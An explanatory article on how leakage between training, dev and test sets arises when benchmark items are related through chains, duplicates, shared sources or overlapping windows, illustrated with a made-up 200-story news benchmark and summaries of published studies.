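# Keeping train, dev and test splits disjoint when benchmark items form sequences

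## Train, dev and test sets, leakage and the three meanings of zero-shot

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. Each scored unit, such as a question, a stretch of a recording or a forecast for one date, is called an *item*. A good score on items a model has learned from is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones. Benchmark makers therefore divide the collection before training starts into a training set, a development set (or "dev set", often called a "validation set") and a test set, and they report the score on the test set.

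A train/test split works if the model learns the task in general from the training items and nothing more about the particular test items. Many benchmarks break this condition because they contain related items, such as successive events of one news story, windows of one heart recording, or several questions about one passage. A split that ignores these ties puts items from the same story, recording or passage in both the training and test sets. The test score then partly reflects what the model learned about that source in training.

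### What each set is for

The learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match the known answers. Teams usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on the dev set. They use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new items. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, compares a leaked test set to a final exam that a student saw weeks before. Even if the student acted honourably, the instructor can't conclude from a high mark that the student learned the material.

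It may seem wasteful to keep dev and test apart, since the model trains on neither. The reason is that choosing is itself a way of fitting. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the dev set has 100 items. Chance moves each version's dev score by about 4 percentage points (the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04$). If the ten chance errors are independent, the best of the ten scores lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the truth, so the winner shows roughly 86% on the dev set. Nothing about it is better than the other nine. (Real versions of one model share many of their mistakes, which makes the bonus smaller.)

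In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed several large published searches over model settings, each with a separate test set. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which tuning hardly improved the test result at any point. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the search ended on the best setting it had picked along the way. In about 10%, it ended on a setting that did worse on new data than the first setting tried.

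Neural networks pass over the training data many times, and researchers commonly check the dev score after each pass and keep the best-scoring version of the model, so the dev set becomes part of training. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, argues that this led researchers to compare model versions on the test set. In a sample of 100 papers from the 2010 and 2020 proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, half of the 2010 papers evaluated fewer than four models on test data, but only a quarter of the 2020 papers did. Van der Goot proposes adding a fourth "tune" set for picking the best pass. In a trial with two parsers, this made almost no difference to the final test scores, but it left researchers with a dev set they could still analyse without being misled. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*,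 classify data by function, so data used to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep are development data, whatever their label.

It is less clear how much damage repeated use of a test set does in practice. Each look at the score gives the people choosing the next model a little information about the test set. But Schneider and colleagues also cite a large study of Kaggle, a site for prediction contests where entrants repeatedly score themselves against one public test set. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

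### A running example: 200 news chains

A made-up benchmark contains 200 news stories, each consisting of five linked events. In one story, a dockworkers' union votes to strike, the port closes, a factory halts because it lacks parts, the government names a mediator, and the two sides sign a deal. Each event supplies one item, which consists of a short account of the situation that day and a question about what happened next. The five items from a story are *related items*, meaning that one carries information about the answer to another beyond what it teaches about the task in general. An ordered set of related items is a *chain*. The benchmark has 1,000 items in total, which its makers split into 800 for training, 100 for dev and 100 for test.

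Suppose they ignore the chains and assign each of the 1,000 items to a split at random. This is a *random item split*. The strike vote item goes into the test set. In it, the dockworkers vote tomorrow on the employers' last offer, and the model must predict the result. The deal item goes into the training set. Its text describes how negotiators for the dockworkers and the port met again under the mediator nineteen days into the strike, and its answer is that they signed.

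No copy of the test question appears in the training data, but a training item about the deal that ended the strike reveals that the strike took place. A model that has retained that item and recognises the port can answer "they strike" without knowing how labour disputes tend to go. The benchmark was supposed to measure whether a model can reason about a fresh dispute from the offer, the mood of the members and the record of earlier votes. Nearly every test item has at least one companion in the training set, because each of the other four events in its chain has an 80% chance of landing there.

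### Overlap that involves the dev set

Most warnings concern overlap between training and test data. Overlap with the dev set does harm too, by a different route.

In the example of the ten equally good versions, the winner scored 86% on the dev set through luck and would average 80% on an unrelated test set. If the dev and test sets share chains, some of that luck carries over. A version that happens to do well on the port dispute gets the port closure right in the dev set, wins partly for that reason, and then gets the mediator right in the test set. If a version's chance errors on dev and test have a correlation of 0.5, the winner keeps about half of its six-point gain, and the team reports 83% for a model whose accuracy on new stories is 80%. This can happen even if the training set is unrelated to both.

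When train and dev overlap, the team may pick the wrong model. Versions that memorise chains score well on a dev set full of the same chains and beat versions that learned something more general. *Beyond development* (2024), a study of machine learning in structural engineering, gives a real example. It compared plain linear models with random forests, which average many decision trees and can follow individual data points closely. It used cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion until every observation has been held out once. The forests had lower error when the study split observations at random. When it kept observations with the same values of two design variables together, the forests' error rose sharply, the linear models' error barely changed, and the ranking reversed.

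A clean test set doesn't fix this, because it gives an accurate score for an inferior model after the better one has been discarded. The same overlap also makes it harder to decide when to stop training, since the dev score can keep rising while the model is only memorising. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) develops a correction for cross-validation on dependent observations, which substantially improved both model choice and error estimates in simulations and on real data.

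Repeating the shuffle does not help either. Baygin and colleagues point out that every reshuffle leaves the same kind of link between items on opposite sides of the split, so the scores may agree with one another while all measuring the wrong thing.

### What counts as leakage

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses "data leakage" narrowly, only for test samples that appear in the training set. The split of the news chains has no leakage by that standard, which is a good reason to want a wider definition.

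*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to predict) that "should not be legitimately available" to the model. A model that predicts the vote can legitimately use reports of earlier strikes at the port, but not an account of the deal that ended this one, because nobody will have that account on the eve of a vote. Since one can't tell whether a piece of information leaks without first stating what the model is for, the paper makes the modelling goal an explicit part of its framework. It does so partly to cover cases in which the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed samples fails, which earlier treatments had handled badly.

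Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage by its effect on the data: a spurious link between inputs and answers, produced by the way someone collected, sampled or prepared them. The link is missing from the population the scientific claim is about, so the measured performance usually comes out too high. They sort the causes into eight types:

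| Family | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | no test set; preprocessing on both together; choosing input features on both together; duplicates |
| Illegitimate features | inputs that stand in for the answer or would be unavailable at prediction time |
| Test set not drawn from the distribution of interest | test data older than training data; dependence between training and test samples; biased sampling |

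Dependence between samples is thus a separate type of leakage, in a different family from duplicates, and removing every duplicate does not eliminate it. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a documentation page for a data-checking tool, treats the two as the same phenomenon at different levels, the sample and the unit it came from. This fits neighbouring video frames well but the news chains less well, since the strike item and the deal item may not have a sentence in common.

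As an exception, Kapoor and Narayanan don't count dependence between training and test data as leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence. They do find leakage in a study in histopathology (the examination of tissue under a microscope) that had observations of the same patients in both sets, although its claim was about predicting gene mutations in new patients.

Combined, the two definitions describe *leakage* as information that reaches the model in training or testing but that it would not have in the use the score is meant to predict. Leakage is *direct* if the training data contained the test item or a copy of it, and *indirect* if it contained only related items. The strike vote and the deal are an example of indirect leakage.

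Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers from 17 fields that document errors in their own fields. All 22 report leakage, and together they count 294 affected papers. (The 2022 preprint gave 329, a figure that still circulates.) Kapoor and Narayanan call their result a lower bound, because fields name the problem differently and most reviewers read only a paper's text and never its code. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had 41 papers from 30 fields in May 2024, with 648 affected papers. Eleven of the 41 entries list dependence between samples as one of the faults. These counts include only the cases people looked for and found, and don't measure the share of all published work that suffers from leakage or how many points leakage adds to a score.

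### Three things "zero-shot" can mean

A zero-shot result comes from a model that had no training on the thing tested. Authors define "the thing tested" in at least three different ways.

In the older sense of zero-shot, the model has seen no labelled examples of the test *classes*. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao et al., 2016), the training labels come from a set of seen classes $\mathcal{S}$, the test labels come from a set of unseen classes $\mathcal{U}$, and the two sets don't overlap. For example, a model that has learned horses, and has a description of zebras as striped horses, must pick out a zebra. A good score is evidence that the model can recognise a category without a labelled example of it, but in the conventional set-up every test image belongs to an unseen class and the model chooses only among those classes.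 Chao and colleagues consider this hardly realistic. In their "generalized" version, the model chooses among seen and unseen classes together.

In the second sense, the *task* is new. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) dates the change to 2021, when OpenAI's image model CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet image collection from 11.5% to 76.2%. A current example is *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026), in which speech models classify recordings on held-out tasks from written definitions of the labels, with no worked examples. A reader may conclude from such a result that the model can do a new task from a description, though its training may have included very similar material.

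The third sense concerns the *dataset* or data series. A pretrained model handles a collection it was not trained on, or forecasts a town's electricity demand, without fine-tuning (further training on that data). The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), used the term this way. It treated unseen datasets as a stand-in for unseen tasks, but acknowledged that some of them really test robustness to a change in the data. A good zero-shot score in this sense supports the claim that the model will work on a new collection without further training, but the task and the classes may both be familiar to it.

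Some definitions of zero-shot don't require anything to be unseen. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) describes what people typically call zero-shot inference as performing any task in a domain, on any input, with no additional training. This definition rules out further training after pretraining but doesn't restrict what the pretraining data contained. *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (2026) objects that existing "zero-shot" tests on the nodes of a graph use labelled data from the same graph the model was pretrained on.

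All three zero-shot labels can be accurate on the news benchmark while the port dispute leaks. If every item about naming a mediator is removed from training and only those items are used for testing, the class is unseen, but the strike and the deal remain in the training set. If a model is trained on "what happened next?" and tested on "what caused this?", the task is unseen, but both sets of questions cover the same 200 stories. If a pretrained language model is tested on all 1,000 items without further training, the benchmark has no training set to inspect, and the model's pretraining data may include newspaper reports about the port.

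## The ways in which benchmark items are related

Questions about a strike vote and a later labor deal are related if both events belong to the same dispute. Two copies of a question are related because their content is the same. Questions about two stock indices that crashed in the same week are related less obviously, possibly through a common cause. A check that detects one of these relations usually misses the others.

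One thought experiment works for all of them. Take a training item $x$ and a test item $t$. Swap $x$ for a fresh item $x'$ of the same kind from an unrelated source, retrain the model, and see whether its chance of getting $t$ right goes down:

$$\Delta(x\to t)=P(t\text{ correct}\mid D,x)-P(t\text{ correct}\mid D,x')$$

Here $D$ is the rest of the training data, and the second term is an average over possible replacements. If $\Delta$ is positive, $x$ gives the model something about $t$ that another item of its kind wouldn't. If $\Delta$ is zero, $x$ only teaches the task. Replace the port deal with a deal from some other strike, and the model still learns how such disputes end, but it no longer learns that these dockworkers walked out. (Retraining for every pair would cost far too much. The swap is useful for settling arguments about particular pairs, and most relations have a cheaper test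 of their own.)

### Copies and duplicates

An *exact copy* has the same content as the test item, though its formatting may differ. A comparison that ignores case, punctuation and spacing will find it.

A *near-duplicate* is almost identical in form to another item. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) define near-duplicate photographs as images from the same camera shot that differ only in processing, such as a colour shift or a change of scale. They use a separate class, "very similar", for pairs whose content differs but which one can tell apart only at second glance. They searched for candidates in the CIFAR image collections by using a neural network to match each test image with its closest training image. A person then reviewed the pairs, closest first, and stopped after twenty unrelated pairs in a row. A distance cut-off alone would have caught most of the duplicates,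 but also many pairs that were not duplicates.

Near-duplicates in text often differ by a word or two. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, studied three collections of trivia and search-engine questions. None contained an exact duplicate, but between 28% and 34% of the sampled test questions had a paraphrase in the training set. For example, a test question about who "plays" Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie* has a training paraphrase that uses "does" instead.

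A *semantic duplicate* has the same content in different words or form. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, a benchmark task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a function that does the same thing with a different algorithm and is described in different words. Comparing words finds few semantic duplicates. Of the standard filters that developers use to keep benchmark items out of training data, the best removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs the researchers had found. Finding the rest requires judging whether a person who can solve one item in a pair can solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model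 for this, but it missed 30% of the programming-contest pairs in which a human had judged the training problem to be a more general version of the test problem.

### Shared sources

Items have a *shared source* if they derive from the same patient, document, speaker or problem template. They may look nothing alike, so identifying them requires records such as patient numbers, passage IDs or the settings of the program that generated the problem. For example, MuSR is a benchmark of reasoning problems told as long stories. For its murder mysteries, a program builds a tree of clues and conclusions, then has a language model write a story around it. Two stories from the same tree can differ in every sentence but have the same solution.

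The boundaries between these classes are not always clear. *On Leaky Datasets and a Clever Horse* (Sela, 2024), a blog post from a company that sells tools for inspecting image data, reports a similarity search on the official split of the Stanford Dogs photographs. The search flagged 975 of 8,580 test images, many of them pictures of one dog taken in quick succession. These are separate shots, so they don't meet the strict definition of a near-duplicate, but they share a source.

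Test theory, the statistics of exams, offers a way to detect questions that share a source. Its models normally assume that a person's answers to different questions are independent once their ability is known. Reading tests break this assumption because, according to *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018), answers to questions on the same passage tend to stay correlated after accounting for ability. Testers measure this by subtracting each person's expected score on a question from their actual score, then correlating the remainders for pairs of questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used language models as the test takers and found that about 1% of item pairs in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, had correlations above 0.20, a common threshold. It attributes these to shared templates or topics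 and considers the problem small.

That 1% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a small share of related pairs can include every item. The news benchmark has 499,500 possible pairs of items. Each of its 200 chains contains ten pairs, so only 2,000 pairs (0.4%) are related, yet every item has four relatives. A high correlation also does not reveal its cause. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) repeats an older distinction between items that depend on a hidden common factor and items that are very similar in content or position.

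### Overlapping windows

Researchers who recognise activities from body sensors cut each recording into short windows and classify each window as walking, sitting and so on. Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, draw a small case. The recording is a row of readings $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$, each window holds six of them, and the next window starts one reading later:

- $w_1$ holds $s_1$ to $s_6$
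- $w_2$ holds $s_2$ to $s_7$
- $w_3$ holds $s_3$ to $s_8$

All three windows contain $s_3$ to $s_6$. Windows $w_1$ and $w_2$ also share $s_2$, and $w_2$ and $w_3$ also share $s_7$. If $w_2$ goes into the test set while $w_1$ and $w_3$ stay in training, every reading in $w_2$ also appears in the training data.

Two windows of length $L$ that lie $k$ steps of size $d$ apart share $\max(0, L-kd)$ readings. Many studies use a 50% overlap, so the first half of each window is also the second half of the window before it, and its second half is the first half of the window after it. If a random split puts 80% of windows in training, about 64% of test windows have both neighbours in training and therefore contain no new readings. One study that Tello and colleagues review, on walking over a sensor carpet, used three-second windows with a step of 0.02 seconds. Neighbouring windows share more than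 99% of their data, and each window overlaps 149 others on either side.

Start and end times are enough to detect overlap, but removing overlap doesn't make the windows independent. Suppose someone walks for ten minutes and the researchers cut the walk into 120 separate five-second windows. No two windows share a reading, but all of them record the same gait from the same sensor in the same position, and all carry the label "walking". For each test window, a random split puts about 95 of the other 119 windows into training. Tello and colleagues expect strong correlation between consecutive windows in any long activity. In published comparisons, random splits gave higher scores whether or not the windows overlapped.

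### Chains and common causes

In a chain, each step affects the next and leaves traces in later accounts. Two items belong to the same chain if the text or answer of one states or presupposes how the other turned out. For example, an item about negotiations nineteen days into a strike clearly meets this test when paired with an item asking whether the strike would begin, because it presupposes that the strike began.

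Score correlations are a poor substitute for reading the items when looking for related ones. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* describes a language exam in which the items are successive turns of one conversation and test takers get feedback along the way. Even so, after controlling for total score, the average correlation between adjacent items was 0.15, compared with 0.13 over all pairs. Scores on two turns can be almost uncorrelated even if the second turn repeats the answer to the first, and training a model on the second turn would then leak that answer.

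Separate series can also be related through a *common cause* at the same dates. For example, training a model on the fall of Germany's DAX index in the COVID-19 crash gives it information about the S&P 500 in those weeks (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*). The signs of this are overlapping dates and a shock that moved both series.

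### Which relations carry over, and which have a direction

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever A is related to B and B is related to C, A is also related to C. It is *symmetric* if, whenever A is related to B, B is also related to A.

| Relation | Transitive? | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | yes |
| Near-duplicate (same camera shot) | yes | yes |
| Similarity above a threshold | no | yes |
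| Semantic duplicate (same task) | yes | yes |
| Training task covers the test task | yes | no |
| Shared source | yes, if each item has only one source | yes |
| Overlapping windows | no | yes |
| Neighbouring steps of a chain | no | no: the later step reveals more |
| Common cause at the same dates | no | yes |

Symmetric, transitive relations sort items into separate groups, but similarity scores don't, because similarity isn't transitive. Software often represents items as vectors and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them. If A and B have a cosine of 0.8, they are about 37 degrees apart. If B and C are also 37 degrees apart, A and C can be 74 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.28. With a threshold of 0.8, B then counts as a duplicate of both A and C, though A and C have little in common. The same is true of windows. In the example above, $w_4$ shares three readings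 with $w_1$ and three with $w_7$, but $w_1$ and $w_7$ share none.

Two benchmark items can each share a source with a third item but not with each other. Suppose one speaker records sentences X and Y, and a second speaker records sentence Y. The first two recordings share a speaker and the last two share a sentence, but the first and last share neither. Anyone building a grouped split has to decide how far to follow such links.

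Direction matters because a split may leak information when one of two related items is in training and the other is in test, but not when they are swapped. Reports of a deal mention the strike as background. Reports written just before the vote can't mention the terms of the deal, although they may reveal what is already scheduled, such as the date of a hearing. Semantic duplicates can have a direction too. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training task as a duplicate if it is harder than the test task and includes it. For example, a program that sorts lists of any length will sort a list of five, but one that sorts only five items doesn't solve the general task.

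### One collection, split four ways

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a collection in which they control what the two sides of a split share. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and expand each into an outline of people, places and dates. GPT-4o then wrote 15 documents from each outline, in five styles (news, social media, encyclopedia, corporate manual and blog), and five questions per document. They removed repeated questions and those that GPT-4o could answer without the document, and turned the remaining 3,036 into multiple-choice questions with four options.

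They then trained Llama and Gemma models on the documents or the outlines, never on the questions, mixing 5% fiction with 95% ordinary web text.

| Split | Held out | Still shared with training | Gain on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | one document per style for each event | events and styles | among the largest |
| Style | all news, or all blogs | events | similar to the document split |
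| Event | a third of the events | styles | smaller |
| Event, outlines only | outlines of a third of the events | outline format | smallest |

All four splits are disjoint in that no training text reappears in the held-out set. In the document split, though, the training texts cover every event described in the held-out texts. As expected, all models predicted held-out documents better under the document split than under the event split, but the difference was small.

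On the event split, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 31.9% to 45.3% (13.4 points) on questions about events it had seen and from 30.5% to 43.4% (12.9 points) on questions about events it had not. Treating the questions as independent gives the half-point difference a standard error of about 1.7 points, but questions about the same event are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Surprisingly, having seen the event made no detectable difference on this measure.

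The improvement on held-out events can't have come from learning their facts, unless the invented events resemble one another more than intended, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect. Part of it came from a quirk of the test. The phrase "Western and Eastern" had accidentally become an option in nearly a third of the questions, and the untrained model often chose it. More than a quarter of the newly correct answers, on both sides of the split, came from questions where the model had first picked that phrase. Splitting by event doesn't remove shared patterns from the program that wrote all the documents, questions and options. A claim that splits are disjoint is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in what respect.

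### Hard cases

Two questions are related if the same fact answers both. One *FictionalQA* question asks where a "Ring of Silence Protocol" had its first pilot test. Another, from a different document about the same event, asks where a sound-absorbing moat was first used. The answer to both is Lake Ypsilon. Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed questions with identical wording, so both of these stayed in the dataset. If one were replaced with a question about some other invention, the model would no longer get the location from it. Splitting the dataset by event keeps the two questions together, but splitting it by document may separate them.

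Items that share only an answer are much less closely related than items that share a fact. Lewis and colleagues measured the two separately and found that 64% of test questions in their Natural Questions set had an answer that also occurred in training, but only about 33% had a paraphrase there. If two questions about different parts of David Bowie's career both have his name as the answer, training on the first teaches a model only that Bowie is the kind of answer the benchmark tends to use. That can still help a weak model, and one of the models they tested almost never produced an answer it hadn't seen in training. Answers that recur are also more common, so some of this effect is due to frequency. It seems fair to call this ordinary learning of the task, unless the benchmark is presented as a test of answers that are new to the model.

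**Two unrelated puzzles with one solution method.** Spiesberger and colleagues count two puzzles as duplicates if they have different stories but identical algorithms. Sharing a common technique such as dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems, isn't enough. Pairs with different stories and identical algorithms made up 63% of the duplicates they confirmed for the CodeForces programming contests.

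The swap test suggests that whether two items are related also depends on how many other training items teach the same method. If a third of 800 training puzzles use the method, removing one makes no difference, and the model has learned the task. But if only one training puzzle uses it, removing that puzzle leaves the model with no example of the method, so the pair is related. Two items can therefore stop being related when the training set grows.

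The MuSR mysteries are harder to classify. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on rewritten versions of half of them, its accuracy rose just as much on the other half. No particular pair of items explains that gain, so by the swap test the model learned the task. But its score on a different detective benchmark didn't change, which suggests that it learned to solve MuSR's kind of mystery rather than to deduce in general. That evidence is weak, because the model scored near chance on the second benchmark throughout.

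**Parts (a) and (b) of one exam question** are related if the solution to one helps with the other. Suppose students must find how fast a dropped stone hits the ground in part (a) and how deep it sinks into the sand in part (b). A worked solution to (b) contains the answer to (a), and finding the answer to (a) is half the work of solving (b), so the parts are related in both directions and belong in the same split. Parts that share only a question number, such as (a) on stones and (b) on lenses, aren't related.

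Test theory would cast the net wider. Myszkowski and Storme (2024), in *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices*, study a pattern-completion test whose later puzzles reuse the rules of earlier ones. They model the log-odds that person $i$ solves puzzle $j$ as

$$a_j(\theta_i-b_j)+l\,X_{i,j-1}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's ability, $b_j$ the puzzle's difficulty and $a_j$ how sharply the puzzle separates strong from weak solvers. $X_{i,j-1}$ is 1 if the person solved the previous puzzle and 0 otherwise, and $l$ is the effect of having done so. This model fitted the data better than one without the last term. One explanation they offer is that people learn a rule on one puzzle and use it on the next. For an examiner who wants to measure fixed ability, that is a nuisance. For a model in training, picking up a rule that recurs throughout the test is ordinary learning, and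 only a rule or result peculiar to the two items would make them related.

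## Why a related training item raises the test score

By the swap test, a related training item raises a model's chance of getting one particular test item right. To conclude that a random item split inflates the score on a whole benchmark, one needs four premises:

1. The split puts related items on opposite sides.
2. Related items share something that helps to predict the answer.
3. The model can pick this up in training.
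4. The items the model will face in use have no such relatives in its training data.

If related training items will also be available when the model is used, they still raise the score, but the score isn't misleading. Any of the four conditions can be false for a particular benchmark.

### How often a random split separates relatives

The *leakage rate* is the share of test items that have at least one related item in training. Take a benchmark made of groups of $V$ related items, and a split that sends each item to training with probability $p$, independently of the others. A test item has $V-1$ relatives. Each of them misses the training set with probability $1-p$, so all of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^{V-1}$. The leakage rate is therefore

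$$1-(1-p)^{V-1}$$

With $p=0.8$ this gives 80% for pairs, 96% for triples and 99.84% for the five-event news chains. A test set of 100 news items would usually not contain a single clean one. (The makers of the news benchmark draw exactly 800 training items instead of tossing a coin for each, but that only changes the last figure to 99.85%.)

These figures hold if any two events in a chain are related. If only adjacent events are related, the first and last events have one relative each and the three in the middle have two, so the average is $(2\times0.80+3\times0.96)/5=89.6\%$. If only later events reveal earlier ones, four events can reveal the first and none can reveal the last, so the average is 75%.

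A larger benchmark does not lower the leakage rate, because the number of items does not appear in the formula. Reducing the training share lowers the rate very slowly. To get it below 10% for five-event chains, the training set would have to hold less than 2.6% of the items. Having few related items to begin with is more effective. If 900 of 1,000 items stand alone and the other 100 form chains, the rate is about 10%.

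Randomly splitting a real dataset can leave many test items with close relatives in training. *Refnd* (2026), which presents a tool for splitting datasets of related items, examines a random split of peptides (short chains of amino acids). In the test set, 1,494 sequences had a close relative in training, and only 231 had no training sequence more than 50% identical to them.

A split that keeps one kind of related item together can still separate another kind. *TRACTA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about events over time, contains 200 synthetic runs. It assigns whole runs to training (140), dev (30) and test (30), so all windows from one run stay in the same set. But the runs also form 100 pairs, each with one positive and one negative run that follow the same schedule of timestamps, and the split doesn't keep the pairs together. For $V=2$ and $p=0.7$, the formula predicts that 70% of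 test runs have their partner in training. In *TRACTA*, 19 of the 30 test runs do (63%).

Sometimes the leakage rate can't be determined because the records of shared sources are missing. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audits the UCR archive, a collection of time series for testing classifiers. It marks a split "unknown" when neither the documentation nor the released data settles whether the same subject, device or recording session supplied series to both the training and test sets.

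### What relatives share

The leakage rate counts related items regardless of how much they reveal about the answers. The strike vote and the deal have different questions and different answers, so it isn't obvious what a model could copy from one to the other.

*bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage in biomedical models, notes that a near-duplicate in the training data can make a test sample artificially easy without explicitly encoding its outcome. Related items can also have related outcomes. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) examines models that predict which lines of a program will be deleted. Programmers add lines in batches called commits, and lines from one commit share their context and much of what later happens to them, so they tend to be deleted together. Of the lines written in one half-year and deleted within a year, 44% were deleted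 in the 100 largest deletion events. If the training data includes deleted lines from a commit, a model can use them to predict that the commit's other lines are likely to be deleted too.

A simple statistical model shows how much such sharing is worth. Rabinowicz and Rosset use a version of it with input features. Without them, it is

$$y_{ij}=b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the numerical answer to item $j$ in group $i$, such as how far cargo traffic at the port deviates from normal on the day of one event. The *group effect* $b_i$ is the part of the answer that all items in the group share, for instance because the port is having a bad year. The noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is specific to each item. The group effect and the noise are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call this a random-intercept model because each group has its own randomly drawn baseline.

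For an item from a new group, the best guess is 0, and the expected squared error is $1+1=2.0$. Now put $m$ siblings of the item in training. Their answers are noisy readings of the same $b_i$, and the best guess is their sum divided by $m+1$. If the four siblings have the answers 1.5, 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, the guess is $5/5=1.0$, a little below their average of 1.25 because part of that average is probably noise. The remaining uncertainty about $b_i$ has a variance of $1/(m+1)$, and the item's own noise adds 1:

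| Siblings in training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

With four siblings in training, the best possible error is 1.2, compared with 2.0 for a new group. The first sibling accounts for 0.5 of this 0.8 difference, so a clean-up that removes the other three but leaves one behind closes only 0.3 of the gap. Under a random split with $p=0.8$, the number of siblings in training varies from item to item, and a team would report an average error of 1.25 for a predictor whose error on new stories is 2.0.

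Related training items help little when the group effect is small. If its variance is 0.1 instead of 1, four siblings reduce the error only from 1.10 to 1.07, although the leakage rate is still 99.84%. A related item can even lower the score. Each pair in *TRACTA* has one run of each kind, so a model that recognised a schedule of timestamps and copied the label of the training run would be wrong every time.

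### How a model picks it up

The calculation above assumes that the predictor has information about which items are siblings. Most models don't get this information. For example, no field in the news items contains "port dispute, chain 37". One could therefore argue that a model has to learn the general rule because it can't look up the group.

Ordinary inputs often identify the group. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four people and one input, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a model tested on a person it hasn't seen is right about half the time. But if ten recordings of each person are split at random between training and test, the model can learn that a speed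 of 0.4 belongs to a healthy person. It is then right every time, because it only has to recognise the person, which is easier than recognising the disease.

Saeb and colleagues then simulated patients whose measurements combine a disease effect, a personal effect and variation between recordings. When they made people differ more from one another, the error on unseen people rose sharply. With few people in the data, the error under a random split of recordings didn't rise, since the differences that hide the disease also identify the patient. The gap in error between the two splits narrowed as they increased the number of people from 4 to 32.

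Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues tested this on real recordings by shuffling diagnoses between people, so that all recordings of one person had the same meaningless label (*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, 2019). No model can learn about Parkinson's from such labels. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient recording above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On voice recordings from 22 people, split at random between training and test, the AUC with shuffled labels centred on 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses was in the middle of the shuffled results, so the model had learned little or nothing about the disease. In a task where people tapped on a phone screen, the AUC was higher with the true diagnoses than with shuffled ones, so the model had learned something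 about the disease as well as about the people. The shuffled scores were lower when the data included more people.

Gaps between the two kinds of split have a rival explanation. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that splitting by person breaks cross-validation's assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution, so the score on unseen people may be too low. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this in their data, but it can't explain why a model predicts shuffled labels.

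A classifier can recognise whose recording it has been given if people differ in the average or spread of their measurements, even if each person's measurements are independent. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) showed this with synthetic examples in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*. Leaving long gaps between recordings would not remove these differences. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on a random split to identify the child, instead of the diagnosis, made no mistakes.

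Even a date can act as a group label. *RainCheck* (2026) tests forecasts of next-day rain at weather stations in Bangladesh. Under a random split, a random forest given only the station and the calendar date had an AUC of 0.889, higher than that of any model tested on later years, including those given the previous week's rainfall. On later years the same forest scored 0.835, worse than a reference based on long-run averages (0.859). Under the random split, the training data included rainfall at other stations on the day being predicted, which the forest could find from the date alone.

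Neural networks also learn from individual related items. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimates how much the presence of one training image raises the chance that a network classifies a given test image correctly. The method is close to the swap test but removes the training image without replacing it. When one training image raised the chance by more than 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the influences were smaller than that, mostly between images that look very similar but don't come from the same set of photographs.

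For text, *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes a training record with four artificial near-duplicates. The record itself and those four were the five records that most influenced how the model handled it. Models also reproduced records with near-duplicates much more closely than unique ones. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that some of the memorisation researchers attribute to exact repetition may come from near-duplicates.

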